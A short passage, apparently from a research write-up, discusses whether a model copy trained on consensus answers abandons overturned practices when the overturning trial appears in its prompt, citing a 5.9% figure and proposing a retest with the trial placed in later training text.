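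The consensus copy might also drop nearly every overturned practice once the trial is in its prompt, and the 5.9% figure is slight evidence that it would. Graded rewards would then have almost no lock-in to reduce, at least when the model is given the new evidence. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the overturning trial in the model's later training text instead of the prompt, because a model that readily changes its answer when given a document may still give the old answer from memory.
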